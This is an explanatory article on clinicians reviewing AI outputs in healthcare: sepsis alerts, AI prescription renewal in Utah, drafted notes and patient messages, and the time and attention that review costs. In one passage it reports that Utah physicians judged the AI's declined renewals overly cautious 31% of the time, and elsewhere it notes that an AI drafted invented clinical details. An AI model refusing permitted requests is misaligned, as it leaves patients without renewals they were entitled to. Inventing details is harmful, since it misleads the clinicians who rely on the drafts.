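# Reviewer Workload and Disagreement in Human Oversight of AI-Assisted Clinical Decisions

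## What human review of clinical AI involves

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict which patients are getting worse, read scans, draft notes and, in Utah, renew prescriptions. They often have a clinician check the software's output, expecting a trained person to catch its mistakes. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes one such check in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, by a nurse named Adam Hart. An elderly woman had just arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so the standard fluids could have ended up in her lungs. The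 charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume.

The hospital would not comment on the case, so the story relies on Hart's account. Nothing in it shows the alert was wrong about sepsis. The danger came from the order the protocol attached to the alert, and stopping that order required a bedside examination, a refusal and a physician within earshot.

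A reviewer is a clinician who checks an AI output before or after it affects a patient's care. The review arrangement is the set of rules for which outputs reviewers check, who checks them, in what order, and with what power to change the result. Engineers and regulators often speak of keeping a "human in the loop". The survey *Clinical AI in Radiology* defines this as having qualified professionals review outputs and correct them where necessary before they influence care.

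Human review of clinical AI serves two purposes. The first is to catch errors, partly by adding information the software lacks. The health policy professor Ziad Obermeyer told Scientific American that the models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out how a patient walks or answers questions. The second is to keep a person responsible for the decision. A signature does this even if the signer did not look closely, so review can assign responsibility without catching errors. Much of the argument over clinical AI starts from this problem.

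### The main review arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the AI flags a case and a clinician confirms or rejects the flag. According to The Colorado Sun, UCHealth, a hospital system in Colorado, moved the review of sepsis alerts from the bedside to a central team of intensive-care nurses, who each watch as many as 500 patients and can open a patient's chart or look into the room by remote camera.

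AI can also replace one of the two clinicians in double reading. Many breast screening programmes use this method, in which both readers assess the same case, with or without seeing each other's opinion. If the two readings differ, the case usually goes to arbitration, where another reader or a panel makes the final decision.

When AI sorts cases by risk, the sorting determines how much human attention each case gets. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* gives the example of prostate MRI software that rules out some scans on its own and sends uncertain ones to a person. Users can still send any scan to a radiologist, for instance when the image is poor or the output does not match it.

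AI can draft a plan for a physician to edit and sign, as Google's experimental system g-AMIE does. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), primary care physicians accepted the patient message drafted by g-AMIE, after any edits, in 93.3% of test scenarios. They also judged that, on average, 40% of sections needed edits likely to matter clinically, so the acceptance rate does not measure how much correction the drafts needed.

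At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, the clinician decides first and the AI then warns of any concerns about the decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes the network's tool, AI Consult, which runs a large language model in the background each time a clinician finishes a key field of the patient's record. A green mark means no concern. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a safety-critical issue, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the decision remains the clinician's.

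Finally, staff can audit a sample of decisions afterwards. Since January 2026 Utah has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions, in a pilot that should move in stages from full review to sampling. In the first phase a licensed practitioner authorises every request, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. For the next phase, Fortune (2026) and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* report a check on 10% of cases, whereas Healthesystems describes a retrospective review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients. If one renewal in 100 were wrong, 1,000 renewals would contain about ten errors, and a 10% sample would include about one of them. Under either approach, the patient may already have taken the drug before the check.

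### Errors, overrides and alerts

In a hypothetical example, an AI system screens 1,000 emergency patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. It flags 40 of the 50, so its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, is 80%. It does not flag 855 of the 950 patients without sepsis, so its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, is 90%. Only 40 of its 135 flags are correct, so its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is about 30%. This value is lower when the condition is rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same system would produce 8 correct flags and 99 incorrect ones, a positive predictive value of about 7%.

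Now a nurse reviews the 135 flags, with these results:

| | Patients | Flagged by the AI | Nurse accepts the flag | Nurse overrides the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 50 | 40 | 36 | 4 (wrong overrides) |
| No sepsis | 950 | 95 | 15 (missed errors) | 80 (correct overrides) |

An override is a reviewer's decision not to follow the AI output, and it is correct only if the AI was wrong. A missed error is a wrong AI output that the reviewer accepts. The nurse's review cuts the number of patients treated needlessly for sepsis from 95 to 15. It also lowers the share of sepsis patients caught from 80% to 72%, because the nurse dismisses four true flags. The nurse never sees the ten sepsis patients whom the software failed to flag, so checking flags more carefully would not find them.

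Automation bias and alert fatigue lead the nurse to make opposite kinds of errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough independent checking, which adds to the missed errors. Alert fatigue is a declining response to warnings because most of them don't matter, which adds to the wrong overrides. In Scientific American, Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California, estimated that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives. Hospital policy still required bedside staff to evaluate each one, which pulled them away from patients already known to be at high risk.

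Penda had the same problem when it set its thresholds. Early versions of AI Consult raised red alerts over missing parts of the patient's history. The gaps were real, but acting on every one would have required too big a change in how the clinics documented care, so Penda relaxed that rule and kept red alerts for omissions such as missing vital signs. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians may begin to ignore alerts when the threshold is too low.

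To tell a correct override from a wrong one, an evaluator needs a reference standard, which is the best available answer from a source such as a biopsy, long follow-up or an expert panel. Agreement between reviewer and AI cannot replace it, because both may be wrong. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report monthly how often its AI and a licensed physician agree. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the AI declined to renew, the physicians thought it overly cautious 31% of the time. The physicians did not simply approve every AI decision, but these figures cannot establish who was right when they disagreed. The reviewers were also Doctronic's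 own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

### The dispute over the clinician's check

Many regulators and hospitals treat the clinician's check as the main safeguard. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician in the loop* that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization (WHO) all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. They object that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The WHO says humans should "remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions" (quoted in *Beyond the Algorithm*). The EU's AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk systems to assign qualified people who can monitor performance, interpret outputs and intervene.

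Human review can influence whether a clinical AI program is allowed to continue. In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The state declined, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) noted in its reply that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill.

Human review of clinical AI is meant to combine the speed of software with the judgement and context that clinicians bring. Biro and Salvador (2025), in *Understanding the AI Wave*, an issue brief for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), call this the ideal but question the assumption that people review AI output well and consistently. They describe how the clinician's job changes from making decisions to reviewing AI output, and they list habits of mind that make the new job hard. Besides automation bias, these include automation complacency, which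 is the poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails. Confirmation bias leads clinicians to examine an output less thoroughly when it matches what they already suspect, and functional fixedness makes it harder to think of less common diagnoses once the AI has suggested a plausible one. Clinicians who rely on AI for long enough may also lose the skill they need to check it.

Aviation went through a similar change in the 1970s and 1980s, when autopilots shifted pilots from flying to monitoring. Pilots missed warnings, trusted the automation too much and lost manual skill. According to the AHRQ brief, research, redesign and training reduced these problems. The brief recommends that hospitals teach clinicians when to rely on a tool, when to question it and how to intervene. The comparison is hopeful, but it depends on hospitals paying for redesign as well as training.

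Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, are much less hopeful. They argue that human oversight works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection, for three connected reasons:

- AI can amplify existing inequities in health care on a scale that no earlier tool reached.
- Oversight that assumes a single, neutral reviewer does not detect harms that fall on people disadvantaged in several ways at once.
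- Clinicians work under constraints that leave them no room to question an output properly. In many poorer countries, patient loads make constant human availability unrealistic.

They propose treating AI as one input to clinical deliberation, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving legal liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Nicholson Price also thinks current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians.

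The Lancet article is an argument, and the evidence on its central claim is mixed. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a study of 16 Kenyan primary care clinics in which evaluators found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters. Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final documentation. Clinicians therefore failed to stop more than half of them, which is a poor record for a safeguard but better than a purely symbolic one would have. The edits to g-AMIE's drafts and the disagreements in Utah also suggest that review is more than symbolic, but reviewers in both settings knew that checking the AI was their main task, unlike a clinician in the middle of a busy shift.

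Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026), in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, accept that a clinician's presence is not enough for meaningful oversight and name four further conditions. The clinician must understand the system (epistemic capacity), have enough time to examine its output (cognitive space), have the authority to dispute a recommendation (decisional authority), and be able to intervene in practice (intervention effectiveness). The formal names in parentheses are those Yu (2026) lists in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*.

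Each condition can fail while the others hold. Hart knew why the fluids were dangerous, but the charge nurse did not accept his objection, and it took a physician to change the order. The ability to intervene also depends on timing. Penda first considered running AI Consult only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient by then and found it uncomfortable to take them back, so Penda moved the check earlier. A form with a signature box would have recorded neither problem. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, states that a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not demonstrate effective oversight.

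The commentary proposes building the conditions into every stage from procurement to decommissioning, so that safety does not depend on individual vigilance. Sebin and Karaman Sebin find only limited evidence that any such governance process reduces harm, and they advise treating safeguards of this kind as things to test.

The dispute leaves three questions for anyone who sets up or judges a review arrangement. One is how much clinician time review takes. According to the AHRQ brief, clinicians who trust the AI too much save the most time but catch the fewest of its mistakes, while those who check every output in full may gain nothing from using it. The g-AMIE study suggests there is some middle ground, since overseeing the system took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier comparable study.

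Human review also requires a way to settle disagreements between the reviewer and the AI or between two clinicians. In Utah, when the first physician asked for more information before approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case and usually disagreed that more was needed. Doctronic reported 97% agreement, counting cases where either physician found the renewal appropriate. Accepting a yes from either physician can raise the rate but not lower it, so the result depends on both the rule and the physicians' opinions.

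Combining an AI with a clinician does not guarantee that patients will be safer than they would be with either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites studies in which AI alone outperformed clinicians who had access to it on complex reasoning tasks, though such tasks are only part of clinical practice. In Korom and colleagues' study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a later randomised trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the AI improved treatment planning, as judged by experts who did not know which clinicians had used it. However,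 treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

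## What review costs clinicians in time and attention

A hospital that asks clinicians to check an AI system's output has to find the hours for the work. It can estimate them before the system goes live by adding up five kinds of work:

> Review load = (cases reviewed × minutes per case) + extra time on false alarms + disagreements + documentation + cases the AI cannot process

Reviewers take an initial look at every output that the review arrangement sends to them. A false alarm takes longer when the reviewer has to repeat a blood test or walk to the bedside before dismissing it. Disagreements take up a second clinician's time, and in a double-reading programme an AI reader can send extra cases to arbitration. Reviewers also have to record the decision and the reason for it. Clinicians must assess from scratch any blurred scans or incomplete records that the software cannot handle, and this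 work is easy to overlook.

### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example, an AI system screens 10,000 cases a month for a condition that 1% of patients have, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 patients with the condition and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 without it. At 4 minutes each, reviewing all 1,080 flags takes 72 hours a month, or 48 minutes for each patient correctly flagged.

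If specificity rises to 95%, the wrong flags fall to 495 and the total to 585, which takes 39 hours to review. Raising sensitivity to 95% instead would add only five flags and 20 minutes. When a condition is rare, reviewers spend most of their time on patients who do not have it, so the workload depends mainly on specificity.

The other four terms can easily outweigh the first. The table adds them, again with invented values.

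| Work each month | Hours at 90% specificity | Hours at 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First look at every flag (4 minutes) | 72 | 39 |
| Follow-up of one false flag in ten (20 minutes) | 33 | 16.5 |
| Second opinion on one flag in twenty (10 minutes) | 9 | 4.9 |
| Documentation of every flag (1 minute) | 18 | 9.8 |
| Another 200 cases the AI cannot process (9 minutes) | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 162 | about 100 |

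A manager who planned only for the first look would have provided less than half the hours needed in either column. The better system produces 46% fewer flags but reduces total hours by only 38%, because the unprocessable cases take 30 hours with either system.

The 162 hours can save time or add work, depending on what clinicians did before. Reading all 10,000 cases at 4 minutes each would take 667 hours, so a department that used to read every case saves most of that time. That is how AI support could cut screen reading by 44% in MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial. If nobody was checking these patients for the condition before, all 162 hours are new work.

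### How many alerts reviewers receive

Sepsis alerts mostly create new review work, because the software scores every patient in the building all day. Epic, whose electronic health record many US hospitals use, released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and reports that 731 hospitals run it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. At each site they chose the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases. Positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26% across the sites, so clinicians would evaluate roughly three to seven wrongly flagged patients for each correctly flagged one.

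The score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different number of alerts. In return for the extra work, clinicians got some warning. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

Those predictive values count each hospital stay once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, counted both ways on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Counting by patient, they found 6 false alerts for every true one. When they took the highest recent score at each hour of the stay and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24. Nurses and doctors respond to alerts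 one at a time, so the higher figure is probably safer for planning. Wong and colleagues found a similar gap. Over a four-hour horizon, clinicians would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one true case, compared with 4 to 8 over the whole stay.

Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a few hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, however, the model lost most of its limited ability to tell true cases from false ones. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. They attribute this to patients who later develop sepsis often setting off an early false alarm, so that the silence hides the later, correct alert. The damage from silencing may be smaller elsewhere, because the Boston hospitals ran Epic's general version of the model,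 whereas Wong's four sites had tuned theirs to local patients and got better hour-by-hour results.

A hospital can estimate how many flags a new model would raise by running it on the hospital's own past records. In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (2026), researchers did this with past admissions to children's intensive care. They generated predictions every 1, 2 or 12 hours, raised an alert whenever the score passed a threshold, and silenced further alerts for 0, 12 or 24 hours. They then compared each combination's alert burden with that of the warning tool already in use. A hospital can also run the new model live without showing anyone its alerts, as the Boston hospitals did. Either method gives a flag count for the first term of the sum.

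### How long a reviewer spends on a draft

Review time per case is harder to predict, especially when the AI output is a page of text. The most encouraging measurement comes from the g-AMIE study, which found that review took 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text across 60 simulated scenarios.

The study had no group of physicians doing full consultations, so the 40% saving was estimated by comparing two studies. The estimate also leaves out the time for follow-up consultations, which physicians requested instead of sending the drafted message in 6.7% of scenarios. If each of those took as long as a full text consultation, the saving would shrink to about 33%.

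The AI wrote much longer notes than the nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career doctors who did the same intake task for comparison, and reviewers spent slightly longer on the AI's notes. Much of the editing was cutting. Seven of the reviewing physicians later gave interviews and described editing as mentally demanding, partly because one note had to serve the patient, the next clinician and the billing department.

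The effort of editing rarely improved the diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* reports that, as judged by independent physicians, the edits did not improve diagnostic quality in 93.3% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. This means that out of 60 scenarios, editing improved the diagnoses in 4, worsened them in 13 and made no difference in 43. Reviewers also accepted 93.3% of patient messages, but that is a separate measure.

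There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The AI's diagnoses were already good, so edits had more room to worsen them than to improve them. The reviewers had no training in the task. They reliably corrected details the AI had invented, and their edits improved the follow-up recommendations, but a diagnosis score measures neither. Still, a planner who adopts the 40% figure should know that reviewers spent some of the remaining time on edits that made the diagnoses worse.

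A smaller pilot found no time saving. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, built a system that drafts reports for patients with conditions such as high blood pressure, using their medication lists, home readings and a short dialogue. Writing such a report by hand takes 15 minutes or more. Each section appeared next to the chart that supported it, so the physician could check a sentence without changing screens. Three physicians reviewed 24 drafts and compared them with their usual practice on a ten-point scale where 5 meant "the same". They changed only about 8.3% of the text and found one minor safety concern. But on average they rated quality at 4.86 and time saved at 4.79, and the time rating was statistically indistinguishable from no change.

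Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox, in which the physicians verified every report in full, however good the draft, because they were accountable for it. This explanation is plausible, but the study cannot prove it. The physicians rated their review time and nobody measured it, and 14 of the 24 cases were urgent, when skipping a check is hardest to justify. Still, the result shows why a low editing rate is a poor guide to review time. Checking a correct sentence against a chart takes about as long as checking a wrong one, and the reviewer cannot know beforehand which it is.

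### Drafted replies to patients

Researchers have measured the trade-off between writing time and reading time most closely for patient messages. Many patients now message their clinicians through an online portal, and at several hospitals a large language model drafts replies for clinicians to edit and send. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a large Dutch academic hospital who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks and could start each one from the draft or a blank page. The table gives median times in seconds. Because they are medians, the first two columns do not add up to the third.

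| How the clinician replied | Reading before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Draft, at least 10% of wording matched the sent reply | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| Draft, under 10% of wording matched | 54 | 100 | 171 |

A usable draft saved 14 seconds of writing but added 19 seconds of reading. The 4-second difference in total time was well within chance. Clinicians who started with a draft and then discarded most of it had the longest median time, and they made up more than half of those who chose the draft. Replies that kept the draft's wording were longer, with a median of 54 words compared with 34, so patients got more text for about the same clinician time. The study did not examine whether patients wanted longer replies.

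The first American pilots had similar results. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024) found that physicians at UC San Diego with access to drafts read for longer, replied no faster and wrote longer messages. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (2024) found no change in reading, writing or total reply time in a pilot at Stanford. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) summarised the live pilots as showing low use, near-universal editing and inconsistent time savings.

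One larger study did find that AI drafts saved time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) analysed the audit logs of 75 health professionals at a New York health system. Replies that started from a draft took about 7% less time. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives the medians as 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. But the professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts they saw.

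That low rate of use can cancel the gain. Suppose a clinician sees 100 drafts and uses 19 of them, saving 24 seconds each time, or just under 8 minutes in total. Glancing at each of the other 81 for 6 seconds would take up all of that saving. The New York system also made drafts for every incoming message, including the 80% that never received a reply. A workload estimate therefore needs to count every draft clinicians see, because counting only the ones they accept would make the tool look better than it is.

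These systems ran on older models (GPT-4, in the Dutch case), and drafts have since improved. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. On a four-point scale of expected editing effort, where lower is better, Epic's built-in drafts averaged 2.38, while drafts from two systems the hospital managed itself, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 1.46 and 1.41. Nobody timed the editing. Better drafts should shorten the rewriting and reduce the number that clinicians discard, but they will not shorten the reading unless clinicians start to check less.

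A hospital can estimate how much editing AI drafts will need before it buys a drafting tool. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compares model-drafted answers to patient messages with expert clinicians' own replies, sentence by sentence. Anything only in the clinician's reply counts as an expected addition, and anything only in the draft counts as an expected deletion. Drafts from small models without any adaptation contained 26% of what the clinicians wrote, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. The models were especially poor at asking patients for more information.

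This method overstates the work, since a clinician may happily send a sensible draft that differs from what they would have written. Themes, such as reassurance or planning a test, overlapped much more than content did. The method is most useful for comparing products. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that adapting the model to how individual physicians communicate reduced editing by 26%. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, worries that doctors will otherwise spend their energy "playing AI janitor".

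### Drafted notes of the visit

AI scribes record the conversation between clinician and patient and draft the note for the clinician to correct. In the viewpoint article *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) explain why checking the draft can use up the time saved on writing it. Clinicians know what they meant in a note they wrote themselves, but they have to compare an AI draft with the conversation, and if the software left something out, no sentence in the draft will remind them of it. They often do this checking after the patient has gone, sometimes at the end of a clinic of similar patients.

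Some of the work also falls to other people. If a scribe turns "we might consider a scan" into "scan planned", the booking clerk or the next doctor has to work out what was agreed without having been in the room. Preston and colleagues add that writing a note is part of how clinicians, especially trainees, think a case through. They present these downstream effects as plausible but do not measure them.

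Measured results are better for scribes than for message drafts, but still modest. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual practice for two months. Physicians with a scribe called Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group. Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, which is not a clear difference. Both scribe groups used the tool in only about a third of visits and reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

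Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a larger, non-randomised comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 colleagues at five US hospitals. Users spent 16 minutes, or 10%, less a day on documentation. Their time in the record outside working hours did not differ significantly from their colleagues'. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that scribes saved clinicians about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day in a trial that introduced them to groups of clinicians in random order.

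*Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* (2025) pooled 17 studies that counted the time clinicians spent reviewing and editing, and still found a clear reduction in documentation burden. But the studies varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to what a given hospital will get, and the pattern of results suggests that small studies with disappointing findings may have gone unpublished. In the simulated primary care visits of *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (2026), documentation fell from 36.3% of the encounter to 11.2% with an AI scribe, but the encounters as a whole were not significantly shorter.

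Notes probably do better than messages for two reasons. A visit note takes much longer to write than a 34-word reply, so a draft saves more typing. The clinician was also present at the conversation and can often check the draft from memory. Neither advantage applies to a reviewer seeing the case for the first time, as in the g-AMIE arrangement or on a remote sepsis team. Hospitals should be wary of using figures from scribes to plan for that kind of review.

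### Attention and burnout

Review can wear clinicians out as well as take up their time. The World Health Organization describes burnout as the result of chronic workplace stress, marked by exhaustion, cynicism about the job and a reduced sense of effectiveness. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) cites a review that linked burnout among physicians to a doubling of patient safety incidents. If reviewing AI-assisted decisions wears clinicians out, it could therefore undo some of the safety it is meant to provide.

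Clinicians can feel less strain even when a tool saves them no time. In the Stanford message pilot, drafts saved no time, yet clinicians reported lower task load and less emotional exhaustion. In the randomised scribe trial, DAX users saved no measurable time but scored about 40 points lower than the control group on a 400-point scale of task load. Nabla users, who did save time, scored about 32 points lower, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch. The physicians also knew they had a new tool meant to help them, which may have influenced their answers.

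Findings on burnout conflict. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) reports that burnout among clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. It compared the same clinicians before and after, with no control group, and novelty may have affected the results over so short a period. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), a pilot in a single medical group, found no significant change. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-hospital study, said the 16 minutes a day saved in that study were unlikely to fully explain the drops in burnout reported elsewhere.

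Radiologists use more clinical AI than any other specialty, but the evidence on them is thin and less encouraging. *Between automation and alienation* (Can and Nawabi, 2026) describes a survey in China in which radiologists who used AI often reported more burnout, especially if they had heavy workloads and did not much like the software. A one-off survey cannot show which came first, since overstretched departments may be more likely to buy AI and exhausted staff may be more likely to resent it. Still, a department that brings in AI because its radiologists have too much to do is introducing it in the conditions where the survey found the strongest link with burnout.

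### Measuring the load once review begins

Hospitals have three main tools for checking their estimate. Timestamps in the electronic record show when a clinician opened an item, began to respond and signed off. Edit logs show how much of the AI's text the clinician kept. In the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire, people rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did.

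The Dutch study timed each reply from the last time the clinician opened the message. If a doctor read a message in the morning and answered it in the afternoon, the morning reading and any thinking in between were not counted. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues also excluded the 4% of messages where reading took more than 10 minutes and the 4% where writing took more than 6, reasoning that the clinician had probably been interrupted. This is sensible for estimating a typical reply, but it may also remove the hardest cases, where the clinician left the screen to phone a colleague, and a workload budget has to include those. The simplest fix is to report the median and the total hours separately, and to keep the long cases in the total.

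Edit logs count changes but don't show whether they were worth making. An untouched draft may be excellent, or the clinician may not have read it. Heavy editing is equally ambiguous, as the g-AMIE reviewers showed. To assess quality, a hospital has to have someone compare a sample of drafts and final versions with a reference standard.

Questionnaires can measure strain that timing data miss, but only if people fill them in soon after the task. The g-AMIE study had seven interviewees, who completed a modified Task Load Index after the whole study had finished, so their ratings are better evidence of which tasks felt hard than of how hard they were. Self-reported time is even less reliable. In the single-group scribe pilot, most clinicians believed they were saving hours a week outside clinic, but system logs showed a reduction in note-writing of 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over an hour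 in a five-day week. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the logs came only from frequent users and measured note-writing at any time of day, but a hospital that planned its staffing around the survey would probably have overestimated the time saved.

Time logs also miss work done away from the AI screen, such as a nurse walking to a bedside to rule out sepsis. They do not capture the effort of resuming an interrupted task, or the difference between a minute of checking at nine in the morning and one at the end of a night shift. Their main limitation is that they track only the reviewer's time. If a pharmacist spends ten minutes querying a dose that a hurried reviewer approved, the logs record the quick review but not the pharmacist's time. Preston and colleagues argue that evaluations should follow the record to the people who use it next. In practice, a hospital can ask those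 people to note each time they have to correct or chase something, for a few weeks before the system starts and a few weeks after, and add their minutes to the total.

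## Choosing which AI outputs a person must check

Once a hospital has estimated its review load, it has to decide which outputs the available clinicians will look at. It has five main options:

- Clinicians check everything.
- Clinicians check only what the AI flags.
- A person reads every case, and the AI's risk score decides how many people read it.
- The AI decides the cases where it is most reliable and passes the rest to clinicians, an arrangement that researchers call deferral.
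- Clinicians check everything at first and move to sampling as evidence builds.

Under each of these, some errors occur in outputs that nobody checks. The hospital should work out in advance which errors those are and how it would detect them.

### Checking everything

Under full checking, a clinician reviews every AI output, including those where the AI found nothing wrong. This also gives the hospital a record of how often the AI and its clinicians disagree across the whole range of cases, which it needs before it can safely reduce checking.

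Physicians' organisations consider full checking essential when an AI system acts on patients directly. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the Doctronic prescription-renewal pilot only after the state had signed the agreement. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the board argued that a clinician renewing a prescription must reassess the patient for side effects and new drug interactions and check whether the drug still works. In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians added that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse. The college opposes any system that approves renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

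Michael Pfeffer, chief information and digital officer of Stanford Health Care, said on a panel in April 2026 that a human check was neither feasible nor necessary in every instance, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*. Pfeffer said that physicians increasingly trust AI and are not going to check every summary and citation. Pfeffer would keep people involved when someone has to act, for instance when the AI detects that a patient is deteriorating from a lack of fluids and a clinician has to give them.

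Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer of Penn Medicine, told the same panel that hospitals rely on a human in the loop for safety even though people are "terrible at vigilance" over algorithms. He added that there are not enough people to do the job. At Jefferson Health, staff built an AI tool that searches the past year's MRI scans for signs of neurological conditions, and it found more than the team could follow up. Pfeffer advises calculating how many extra specialists a tool will require before switching it on.

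The leaders are more convincing about whether checking is feasible than about whether it is necessary. If physicians have stopped checking summaries, that is not evidence that the summaries are right. Adam Hart's refusal to give fluids in Nevada supports putting the human check at the point where somebody has to act. But if an AI summary had left out the patient's dialysis, and the catheter had been less visible, the person at the bedside would have acted on bad information. A hospital also can't know which outputs are safe to leave unchecked until somebody has checked a good number of them.

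Even when a person checks every output, some errors get through because the reviewer accepts them or lacks the information to notice them. In Utah, physicians judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. If a patient forgets to mention an abnormal kidney test, the AI and the reviewer work from the same incomplete history and may well agree on the wrong answer. To find such errors, a hospital can ask a second clinician to decide a sample of cases again, using the full record and without seeing the AI's output.

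### Checking only what the AI flags

Checking only the flagged cases saves the most time when a condition is rare. In the first worked example on review load, clinicians reviewed 1,080 flagged cases out of 10,000. The other 8,920 included 10 patients whose condition the AI had missed. The hospital would learn of these misses only if the patients came back ill and someone linked the later diagnosis to the AI's original result.

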